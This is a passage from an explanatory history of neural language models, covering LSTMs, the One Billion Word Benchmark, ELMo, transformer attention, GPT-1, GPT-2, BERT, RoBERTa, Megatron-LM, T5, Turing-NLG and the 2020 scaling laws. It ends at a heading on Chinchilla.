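The same mechanism preserves the error signal. Each backward step along the direct path through the cell state multiplies the signal by the forget gate's value. With a value of 0.99, about 82 percent of the signal remains after 20 steps.

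The first LSTMs had no forget gate, so they could not clear their memory. Felix Gers and colleagues added one in 2000. Greff and colleagues later tested eight variants, each with one change, in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. None was significantly better than the standard design, and removing the forget gate or the tanh on the output hurt performance most.

### A common test with a billion words

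Neural language models had done well on small datasets, but few researchers tried new methods on large ones because scaling up took so much work. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, released a free dataset so that anyone could compare methods on the same large text. They took 2.9 billion words of English from a translation contest and removed duplicate sentences, which left about 0.8 billion words. The vocabulary has 793,471 entries. The sentences are in random order, so a model gains nothing from using earlier sentences as context.

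A 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing had a perplexity of 67.6, and 100 processors could train it in three hours. Stupid Backoff had a perplexity of 87.9 after Chelba and colleagues rescaled its scores into probabilities. The best single model, with a perplexity of 51.3, combined a simple recurrent network of 1,024 units with a second component that used sequences of up to nine words. It took ten days to train on 24 processors. It had 20 billion parameters, as did versions with only 256 or 512 recurrent units, so nearly all of the parameters must have been in the second component.

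A weighted average of several models lowered the perplexity to 43.8, which was 35 percent below that of the 5-gram model. The loss was about 10 percent lower. Stupid Backoff received 20 percent of the weight in this average and Kneser-Ney only 6 percent, although Kneser-Ney was much better on its own. A model's contribution to the average depended on whether its errors differed from those of the other models.

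### "Size matters"

Three years later, Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google Brain trained LSTMs on the same benchmark. Their best single model reached a perplexity of 30.0 with 1.04 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the previous record holder had.

The model has two LSTM layers of 8,192 units each. Each layer compresses its output to 1,024 numbers, which limits the number of parameters. A small network builds each input word's vector from its letters, so the model can handle misspellings and unfamiliar names. This network has 72 million parameters, whereas a table of word vectors would have needed 820 million. The output layer still needs a vector for every word in the vocabulary, and it accounts for 820 million of the model's 1.04 billion parameters. The LSTM layers have about 150 million.

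Calculating scores for all 793,471 words at every step would have made training far too slow. Jozefowicz and colleagues trained the model to pick the correct word from among a random sample of 8,192 others, which cut the computation in the output layer about a hundredfold. Even so, the best results took three weeks of training on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once.

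| Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney | 1.76 | 67.6 |
| Simple recurrent network with word-sequence component | 20 | 51.3 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 1,024 units | 0.82 | 48.2 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, no dropout | 3.3 | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, with dropout | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| LSTM, two layers of 8,192 units | 1.8 | 30.6 |
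| Same, with word vectors built from letters | 1.04 | 30.0 |

Under the heading "Size Matters", Jozefowicz and colleagues report that the LSTM layer's size was very important and that their best models were the largest that fit in a GPU's memory. They expected that a very good language model would need to be large and therefore need a lot of data. They compared this with computer vision, where a large collection of labelled images had recently made much better models possible.

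The table supports the claim about layer size, but total parameter count was a poor guide to quality. The three smallest LSTMs have nearly the same number of parameters, because the word tables dominate the total, yet their perplexity falls from 54.1 to 43.7 as the recurrent layer grows fourfold. Dropout lowered perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2 without adding a parameter, by switching off random units during training to keep the network from memorising the text. A mixture-of-experts LSTM reached 137 billion parameters in 2017 by adding parameters that the network uses only occasionally.

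An average of ten LSTMs had a perplexity of 26.1. Adding an elaborate n-gram model lowered this to 23.7, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier combination. Adding the ordinary 5-gram model to the ten LSTMs lowered perplexity by only about one point. In earlier work, recurrent networks had mostly been useful when combined with n-gram models, but the large LSTM worked well without one. It beat the 5-gram model on words of every frequency, and by the most on rare words.

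### From prediction to other language tasks

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI found that a network trained only to predict text had also learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. They trained the network, a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon product reviews for a month on four GPUs. It processed the text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time.

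They then ran the network over film reviews and fitted a simple classifier to its final cell state, using reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. On one standard test, the classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time, up from a previous best of 90.2 percent. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat every earlier result.

Most of this ability lay in a single unit, whose value rose through positive passages and fell through negative ones. A cut-off on this value alone classified 92.3 percent of reviews correctly on another test, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.9 percent. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, it wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network probably learned to track sentiment because an angry review continues differently from a happy one, so tracking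 it lowers the loss. Radford and colleagues left open why the network stored sentiment mostly in one unit.

The ability did not extend far beyond product reviews. Accuracy on Yelp business reviews rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples increased ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.2 percent, slightly below that of a simple classifier that counted word sequences. The network also did poorly at judging similarity of meaning between image captions, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Radford and colleagues proposed using a larger or better-designed model and more varied training text.

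*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to a wide range of tasks with a system called ELMo. Earlier systems often started from fixed word vectors, which give *play* the same numbers in a baseball report and a theatre review. ELMo calculates a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using the whole sentence. It uses two LSTM language models trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. One reads forwards and predicts the next word, and the other reads backwards and predicts the previous word.

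To use ELMo, a researcher keeps its parameters fixed and feeds its vectors into a separate network for the task. That network learns how to weight ELMo's layers. The lower LSTM layer was better for identifying parts of speech, and the upper one for telling apart the senses of a word. The table compares scores, in percent, on six tasks.

| Task | Previous best | System without ELMo | Same system with ELMo |
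|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Identifying who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Finding mentions of the same person or thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Recognising names | 91.9 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Rating sentiment on five levels | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

ELMo set a new record on all six tasks, although on the second the margin was smaller than the variation between training runs. It also reduced the need for labelled data. A system for identifying who did what to whom performed about as well with ELMo and 1 percent of the labelled examples as it did without ELMo and 10 percent. On question answering, ELMo raised the score by 4.7 points, while a rival method that took its vectors from a translation network raised it by 1.8. The rival method also required text paired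 with its translation, which is scarce, while ELMo could learn from any English text.

These gains came from using a language model rather than from making it larger. To save computation, Peters and colleagues had halved the dimensions of the best model by Jozefowicz and colleagues, and accepted a perplexity of 39.7 instead of 30.0. They also trained ELMo a little further on the text of each task, without its labels. On the second task in the table, perplexity fell from 72.1 to 16.8 and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. For sentiment, perplexity fell from 131.5 to 78.6, but accuracy stayed about the same.

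### Why LSTMs were hard to enlarge

Every gate in an LSTM depends on the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, so the network cannot process a token until it has finished the one before. A passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, and an LSTM can use them efficiently only by processing many separate passages in parallel. Jozefowicz and colleagues processed 128 streams of text at once.

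They also traced errors back through only 20 words at a time to limit computation. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017) found in *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* that such a limit mattered little, though it seems likely to make LSTMs neglect distant context. Shortening the limit from 35 words to 4 raised perplexity only from 84 to 88 on a small news corpus.

Their main experiment measured how much context an LSTM uses. They erased its memory before each prediction and let it read only the last few words. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a single-layer LSTM without this limit had a perplexity of 48.

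| Words of context | Kneser-Ney | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 70 |
| 8 | not tested | 54 |
| 12 | not tested | 49 |

With 12 words of context, the restricted LSTM nearly matched the unrestricted one. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio concluded that an LSTM's memory covers about 9 to 13 words. This benchmark is a weak test of longer memory because its sentences are shuffled. But the two LSTMs were also close on the small news corpus, which keeps its sentences in order. There the restricted LSTM scored 87 with 12 words of context, and the unrestricted one scored 84.

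On the corpus of nearly a billion words, the LSTM was no better than the count table when it was limited to four words of context. On the small corpus, which has about a million training words, the LSTM had a perplexity of about 105 with the same four words, against 143 for the count table. Word vectors thus helped most where counts were scarce, and on the large corpus the LSTM's advantage came from its longer context.

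The memory's fixed size also limits the network, since everything it retains from a text must fit into the same cells. In *xLSTM*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) attribute the standard LSTM's weakness on rare words, compared with their newer design, to this limit. They also found that an LSTM has trouble replacing a stored value when it encounters a better one. Kaplan and colleagues had already measured in 2020 how far LSTMs fell behind transformers as both grew.

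Researchers have since found ways to avoid computing the steps one after another. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) treat the hidden states of a whole passage as unknowns in one large system of equations. They start with a guess for every state and correct all the guesses together, and three rounds of correction were enough. They trained an adapted LSTM with nearly 7 billion parameters to a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size.

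This suggests that slow training, more than recurrence itself, had held LSTMs back. However, the adapted LSTM is simpler than the original, because each unit receives only its own previous state and not those of the other units. It also borrows much of its surrounding structure from newer networks, so the result does not show that an LSTM from 2016 would have kept pace with transformers. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) describes another approach, which merges neighbouring states in pairs and keeps merging the results until one state covers the whole sequence. Its experiments used formal languages, which consist of artificial strings built by exact rules, rather than ordinary text.

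## Transformers from 100 million to 17 billion parameters, 2017 to early 2020

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) at Google introduced the transformer, which they designed for translation. It replaces recurrence, which updates a state token by token, with attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on the others. This makes it possible to train on every position of a passage at once. By early 2020 the largest transformer language model had 17 billion parameters.

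### How attention works

A transformer multiplies each token's vector by three grids of parameters to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the network compares its query with the key of every token and takes a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. For all tokens together, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

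The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Each query or key is a list of d numbers. QKᵀ holds the dot product of each query with each key, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one.

Suppose a text begins "Maria says she", and the query for *she* is (1, 1, 0, 2). In this invented example, the query and each key have four numbers, so d is 4, and the network divides the dot product of the query with each key by √d, which is 2.

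| Token | Key | Dot product | After division | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| says | (1, −1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| she | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weight for *Maria* is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e¹), or 0.67. The weighted average of the values is (0.91, 0.33), and most of it comes from *Maria*. Training adjusts the three grids, so the network can learn to connect pronouns with names if that lowers the loss.

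Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and without the division softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would leave almost no error signal to learn from.

One weighted average can blur several kinds of relation, so each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The standard model had eight per layer. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to four times its length, sets negative numbers to zero and shrinks the vector to its original length. Attention does not depend on word order, so the model also adds a signal for each token's position to that token's vector.

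Kaplan and colleagues estimated the number of parameters as 12 × layers × width², which follows from this design. In each layer, attention has four width × width matrices, three for the queries, keys and values and one to combine the heads, for a total of 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward network has two matrices of width × (4 × width), which add another 8 × width².

### Training on all positions at once

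In a transformer, the queries, keys and values of a layer depend only on the output of the layer below, so a GPU can compute them for a whole passage of 1,000 tokens in one large multiplication. The layers still run one after another, so a 12-layer transformer processes the passage in 12 stages, whereas each layer of an LSTM needs 1,000 steps, one for each token.

A language model must not use the token it is predicting. The training program therefore sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. In the example, *says* could draw on *Maria* and itself but not on *she*. One pass through 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 predictions, each based only on the text up to that point, and the program learns from all of them together. This works because the whole training text is already known, but a transformer generating new text still has to produce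 one token at a time.

A GPU could now work in parallel on the tokens within each passage as well as on separate passages, which helped because memory limits how many passages fit at once. Distant words also became easier to connect, since attention links any two positions in one step, while an LSTM carries information through every position between them. But attention compares every pair of tokens, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. An attention layer still takes less computation than a recurrent one on sentences, because they have fewer tokens than each token's vector has numbers.

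On a standard English-German translation test, the larger of two transformers scored 28.4 BLEU after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier result, from a combination of several models, was 26.4. Even the smaller transformer scored 27.3, after 12 hours of training. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training the smaller model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and that Google's previous neural translation system, which scored 24.6 as a single model, had taken about seven times as many.

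### GPT-1 and BERT

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, traces the growth of transformer language models through six sizes, from 100 million to 17 billion parameters. It reports that each increase improved text generation, performance on other language tasks, or both.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
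| GPT-1 | OpenAI | 2018 | 117 million | 800 million words of books |
| BERT | Google | 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB of web pages, news, stories and Wikipedia |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion | 750 GB of web pages |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | the same type of text as Megatron-LM |

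The training text and methods changed along with model size, so the sequence of models alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from adding parameters. Experiments within each project are better evidence.

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books over the One Billion Word Benchmark because the benchmark's shuffled sentences contain no long stretches of connected text. They then fine-tuned the model for each task, which means they continued to train all its parameters on labelled examples, whereas ELMo's users kept its parameters fixed. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks.

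When Radford and colleagues put an LSTM through the same procedure, it averaged 69.1 over eight tasks, compared with 74.7 for the transformer. Without pretraining, the transformer averaged only 59.9. Pretraining thus mattered more than the choice of network, although the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained a transformer to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT is not a language model in the strict sense, because its predictions cannot be combined through the chain rule to give the probability of a text. Its perplexity is therefore not comparable with GPT-1's. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, BERT scored 80.5 after fine-tuning, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

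Size accounts for only part of that lead. A BERT with 110 million parameters, built to match GPT-1 in size, beat it by an average of 4.5 points on eight of the tasks. BERT was trained on four times as much text, but its two-sided context also mattered. When Devlin and colleagues trained the same network on the same text from left to right, its score for finding answers in a passage fell from 87.9 to 77.8.

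Devlin and colleagues also varied the size of BERT while keeping the training procedure the same. Going from 3 layers to 24 wider ones raised accuracy from 77.9 to 86.6 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 79.8 to 87.8 percent at recognising paraphrases. The paraphrase task has only 3,600 labelled examples, which a large network trained from scratch could easily memorise. They believed they were the first to show convincingly that "extreme model sizes", which then meant 340 million parameters, help even on very small tasks, provided the pretraining is sufficient.

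### GPT-2 and tasks without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning still required labelled examples for every task. Radford, Wu and colleagues tried to do without these examples in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). Ordinary web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it. The researchers speculated that a large enough language model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

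This required varied text of decent quality. Much of the available web crawl was unintelligible, so Radford and colleagues collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from other users. The dataset, WebText, contains about 8 million documents. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They trained four models with the same general design as GPT-1, but with passages of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512, and named the largest GPT-2.

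To test the models without changing their parameters, they wrote each task as a text for the model to continue. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:", the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", after an article. To get a translation, they listed some English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

The table shows how results on four language modelling tests varied with model size. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can do only with at least 50 tokens of context. In the Children's Book Test, the model chooses which of ten words is missing from a story, and the table gives the result for common nouns. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles.

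| Parameters | LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | Children's Book Test, accuracy (%) | WikiText-103, perplexity | One Billion Word, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0 | 87.7 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 55.5 | 92.4 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 60.1 | 93.5 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2 | 93.3 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Previous best | 59.2 | 85.7 | 18.3 | 21.8 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where even the LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues did much better, with a perplexity of 30.0. That LSTM had trained on the benchmark's own text, and the benchmark's sentences are shuffled, so a transformer has no distant context to use.

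Radford and colleagues describe the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the parameters adds about the same amount. The table supports this only in part. On LAMBADA, the gain per doubling shrank from about 6 points between the two smallest models to about 3 between the two largest. The loss on WikiText-103 fell more evenly. On the Children's Book Test, the largest model did no better than the model half its size.

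The results on practical tasks were much weaker. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 at answering questions about a passage. This matched or beat three of four systems trained on 127,000 examples, but a system based on BERT came close to the human score of 89. GPT-2's summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It translated French into English at 11.5 BLEU, a poor score, though WebText contained only about 10 megabytes of French because Radford and colleagues had tried to filter out non-English text. On factual questions without a passage, GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent correctly and the smallest model at most 1 percent, while systems that could search for documents reached 30 to 50 percent.

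Some test passages might have been on the web pages in WebText. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 3.2 percent of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also occurred in WebText. Removing every overlapping LAMBADA passage lowered accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so memorised answers cannot explain much of that result.

The paper's most suggestive remark about scaling is that "All models still underfit WebText". A model that is too large for its data does much better on its training text than on new text. GPT-2's loss was similar on both, and lower than the smaller models' loss on both. Longer training was also still helping. These measurements gave no sign that 1.5 billion parameters was near a limit.

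OpenAI at first released only the smallest model, citing the risk that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive text, and then released the others in stages until November 2019. This caution shows that OpenAI already expected larger models to be more capable in practice, including for misuse.

### More training at the same size

In July 2019 Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington reported in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained far too little. They kept the architecture of the larger BERT model and changed the training. They used larger batches of text, chose new words to hide on each pass, and dropped a second exercise in which BERT predicted whether two passages belonged together. Then they added text and trained for longer. Their model has slightly more parameters than BERT only because its vocabulary is larger.

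The last two columns below give accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the score for finding answers in a passage. The number of passages is the batch size times the number of training steps.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Text (GB) | Passages processed (billions) | Inference | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 110 | 16 | 0.26 | 84.4 | 88.5 |
| BERT, larger | 340 | 16 | 0.26 | 86.6 | 90.9 |
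| RoBERTa | 355 | 16 | 0.8 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 355 | 160 | 0.8 | 89.3 | 94.0 |
| RoBERTa, three times as long | 355 | 160 | 2.4 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa, five times as long | 355 | 160 | 4.0 | 90.2 | 94.6 |

Tripling BERT's parameters had raised the two scores by 2.2 and 2.4 points. Better and longer training raised them by a further 3.6 and 3.7 points at almost the same size. Progress in these years therefore did not come from parameter count alone, and anyone comparing models from different groups could easily mistake gains from training for gains from size or design.

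Most of RoBERTa's improvement came in the first step, before Liu and colleagues added any text. In that step they improved the training procedure and also trained on about three times as many passages, counting repeats, so the table does not show how much each change contributed. Training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps then raised each score by less than half a point. The added text was also more varied, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of variety and quantity. Even after the longest run, they saw no sign of overfitting and expected further training to help.

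### Splitting a model across processors

The usual way to train on many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different passages, and the GPUs then average the parameter changes they calculated. This speeds up training, but each GPU must have room for the whole model and the extra numbers that the training program stores for each parameter. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announcement of February 2020, the limit was about 1.3 billion parameters, even on a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory.

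Model parallelism divides a single copy of a model among several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism, one version of this, places different layers on different GPUs, but some GPUs then sit idle while they wait for output from others. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) instead divided the calculations inside each layer. Attention is easy to divide because the heads work independently, so each GPU can compute some of them.

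The feed-forward network must be split more carefully. Each GPU computes a share of the expanded vector from the complete input, applies the nonlinear function to its share, and multiplies the result by the matching part of the second grid of weights. The GPUs then add their partial sums together. If they split the input instead, they would have to exchange results before applying the nonlinear function, because applying it to a sum differs from applying it to each part and then adding. For example, if the function sets negative numbers to zero and the partial results are 3 and −5, applying it to their sum gives 0, but applying it to each and then adding gives 3. Splitting the expanded vector means a transformer layer needs only two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

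Shoeybi and colleagues split each copy of an 8.3-billion-parameter model across 8 GPUs and ran 64 copies in parallel, using 512 GPUs in total. Together the GPUs performed 15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 76 percent of 512 times the speed of a single GPU working alone.

The model resembled GPT-2, and its main novelty was the method of splitting it. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 19.3 with 355 million parameters to 12.8 with 2.5 billion and 10.8 with 8.3 billion. All three models processed the same amount of the same text, which makes this a cleaner test of size than any comparison between GPT-2 and its rivals. The GPT-2 model closest in size to the smallest of the three had a much worse perplexity of 26.4, probably because NVIDIA's training text included Wikipedia, without the test articles, and GPT-2's did not.

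Larger models did not always perform better. Other researchers had found that a BERT with 1.3 billion parameters did worse than one with 336 million. Shoeybi and colleagues traced this apparent limit on size to the placement of layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers in each vector within a steady range. After they moved it, accuracy on school reading comprehension exams rose with size, from 83.0 percent at 336 million parameters to 87.3 percent at 1.3 billion and 89.5 percent at 3.9 billion.

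### T5 and Turing-NLG

Google's T5 had up to 11 billion parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treated every task as producing one text from another, so that the same model and training procedure could handle all of them. The model was trained to respond to "translate English to German: That is good." with "Das ist gut." For a classification task, it wrote the name of the category.

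Raffel and colleagues took T5's training text from the same public web archive that Buck and colleagues had used for n-grams, but filtered it much more strictly. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and removed every page with a curly bracket, since such pages usually contained code. One month of the archive still yielded about 750 gigabytes of text. They split the larger models across Google's own processors. T5 set records in summarisation, question answering and text classification.

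T5's parameter count is not directly comparable with GPT-2's. Like the original Transformer, T5 has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. Each token passes through only one stack, so the 11-billion-parameter T5 does less computation per token than a GPT-style model of the same size.

Turing-NLG returned to plain next-token prediction, with 17 billion parameters in 78 layers. Microsoft combined NVIDIA's method of splitting layers across GPUs with its own technique, ZeRO, which divides the values used to update the parameters among GPUs instead of copying them all to each one. Each copy of the model then needed 4 GPUs instead of 16, and 256 GPUs could do a job that required 1,024 with NVIDIA's software alone. Microsoft deliberately kept the training schedule and type of text close to those of Megatron-LM. Turing-NLG beat it on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA,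 so doubling the parameters still helped at this size, though it also roughly doubled the computation per token.

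## Scaling laws: predicting loss from size, data and compute

Transformers kept predicting text better as they grew to 17 billion parameters. A scaling law quantifies this improvement with a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss from the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the training compute. Developers can use it to estimate the loss of a large training run from small ones, and to decide how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. The best-known early laws, from 2020, predicted loss well but were a poor guide to choosing model size.

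### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that worked best on each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields they tested, the error of the best models followed a power law.

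| Task | Exponent | Error after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | × 0.96 |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | × 0.94 |
| Translation | 0.128 | × 0.92 |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | × 0.81 |
| Image classification | 0.309 | × 0.81 |

Theories of simpler learning problems mostly gave exponents of 0.5 or 1. Real networks improved much more slowly than these theories predicted, and language models improved the slowest. Their exponent of 0.066 means that halving the loss requires nearly 40,000 times as much text.

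Hestness and colleagues trained LSTMs with two and four layers, and a recurrent network of a different design, on up to 40 percent of the One Billion Word Benchmark. Loss fell with almost exactly the same exponent for all of them, so changing the network shifted the curve of loss against data without making it steeper. For character models, a better training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5 percent at every dataset size, roughly what 70 percent more text would have done. This made the old preference for data over algorithms more precise, because an improvement in method was equivalent to a fixed multiple of the data.

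The power law holds only in the middle of the curve. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error must reach a level that no model can improve on. Hestness and colleagues saw this lower limit in toy problems but not in any of the real tasks they tested.

### Model size and data in one formula

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data independently. They trained image classifiers and language models on a grid of combinations and found that one formula described the whole grid. In the letters that later papers use, its core is

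L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and data, and the other letters are constants to fit. E is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the error added by having a finite model, and the third is the error added by having finite data. If only the model grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error levels off at E + B/D^β. The full version also covers models too small to do better than guessing.

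Rosenfeld and colleagues used the formula to predict the results of larger runs with an average error below 5 percent, after fitting it to models with at most a sixteenth as many parameters, trained on at most an eighth as much data. However, their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, and their largest text dataset had 100 million words.

### The three laws of 2020

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published similar measurements for transformers over a much wider range. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and their datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from an enlarged version of GPT-2's WebText. They found three power laws:

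L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Each law applies when nothing else limits the model. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, divided between model size and text to minimize loss. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

The first law gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ample training text, and 2.19 for one with 3 billion parameters. The table shows what the exponents imply in general.

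| Quantity | Loss after doubling | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase in it must be split between more parameters and more tokens. The trend was very regular, but each further equal reduction in loss required far more compute than the last.

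The shape of the transformer had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape of GPT-2. Developers could therefore focus on total size without searching for the ideal number of layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, was higher than loss on WebText by a nearly constant amount, and the two fell together.

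The choice of architecture still mattered. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of the same length. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they fell behind on later tokens. That fits the earlier finding by Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio that an LSTM uses only about the last dozen words. The transformers' loss continued to fall as a power of the token's position, so they gained more from a long passage.

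### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

Because training takes about 6ND operations, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a large model and little text, or a small model and a lot of text. To find the best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model during training:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of parameter updates so far, adjusted for the amount of text in each. The first term is the loss the model would reach after unlimited training, and the second is how far the current loss is above that. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model lowers the first term but raises the second, because each update takes more compute and so the model gets fewer updates.

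Compute is best divided when the second term is about 10 percent of the first, so the developer should stop training while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers usually continued until it was within about 2 percent of that level. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that developers who stopped earlier could reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute by using a model with 2.7 times as many parameters. Larger models also learned more from each token.

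The resulting allocation rule is

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27

C is the theoretical minimum compute, and a practical run takes about twice as much. For one petaflop/s-day, the rule gives 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. For 1,000 petaflop/s-days, it gives about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in compute means 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text.

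Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". This reversed the emphasis of Banko and Brill and of the Google researchers who had argued for more data. It also conflicted with the results of Hestness and colleagues, who had found that the best model size grew more slowly than the data. OpenAI followed the new rule's general direction with GPT-3.

### Where the laws contradict each other

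Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own laws could not all hold indefinitely. They had combined the effects of size and data in another formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. They used this formula to calculate how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which is learning peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text. The required text grows as N^0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much. Under the allocation rule, N grows as C^0.73, so the required text grows as C^0.54, but the text used for training grows only as C^0.27.

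Eventually, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for so little text, so the laws must fail at or before the point where they cross. Kaplan and colleagues extended both lines and placed this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the loss would be 1.7. They warned that small changes in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that a transformer at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the uncertainty no model can remove.

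In 2020 the crossing looked remote. Within two years, DeepMind was spending about 6,700 petaflop/s-days on a single model.

### Chinchilla

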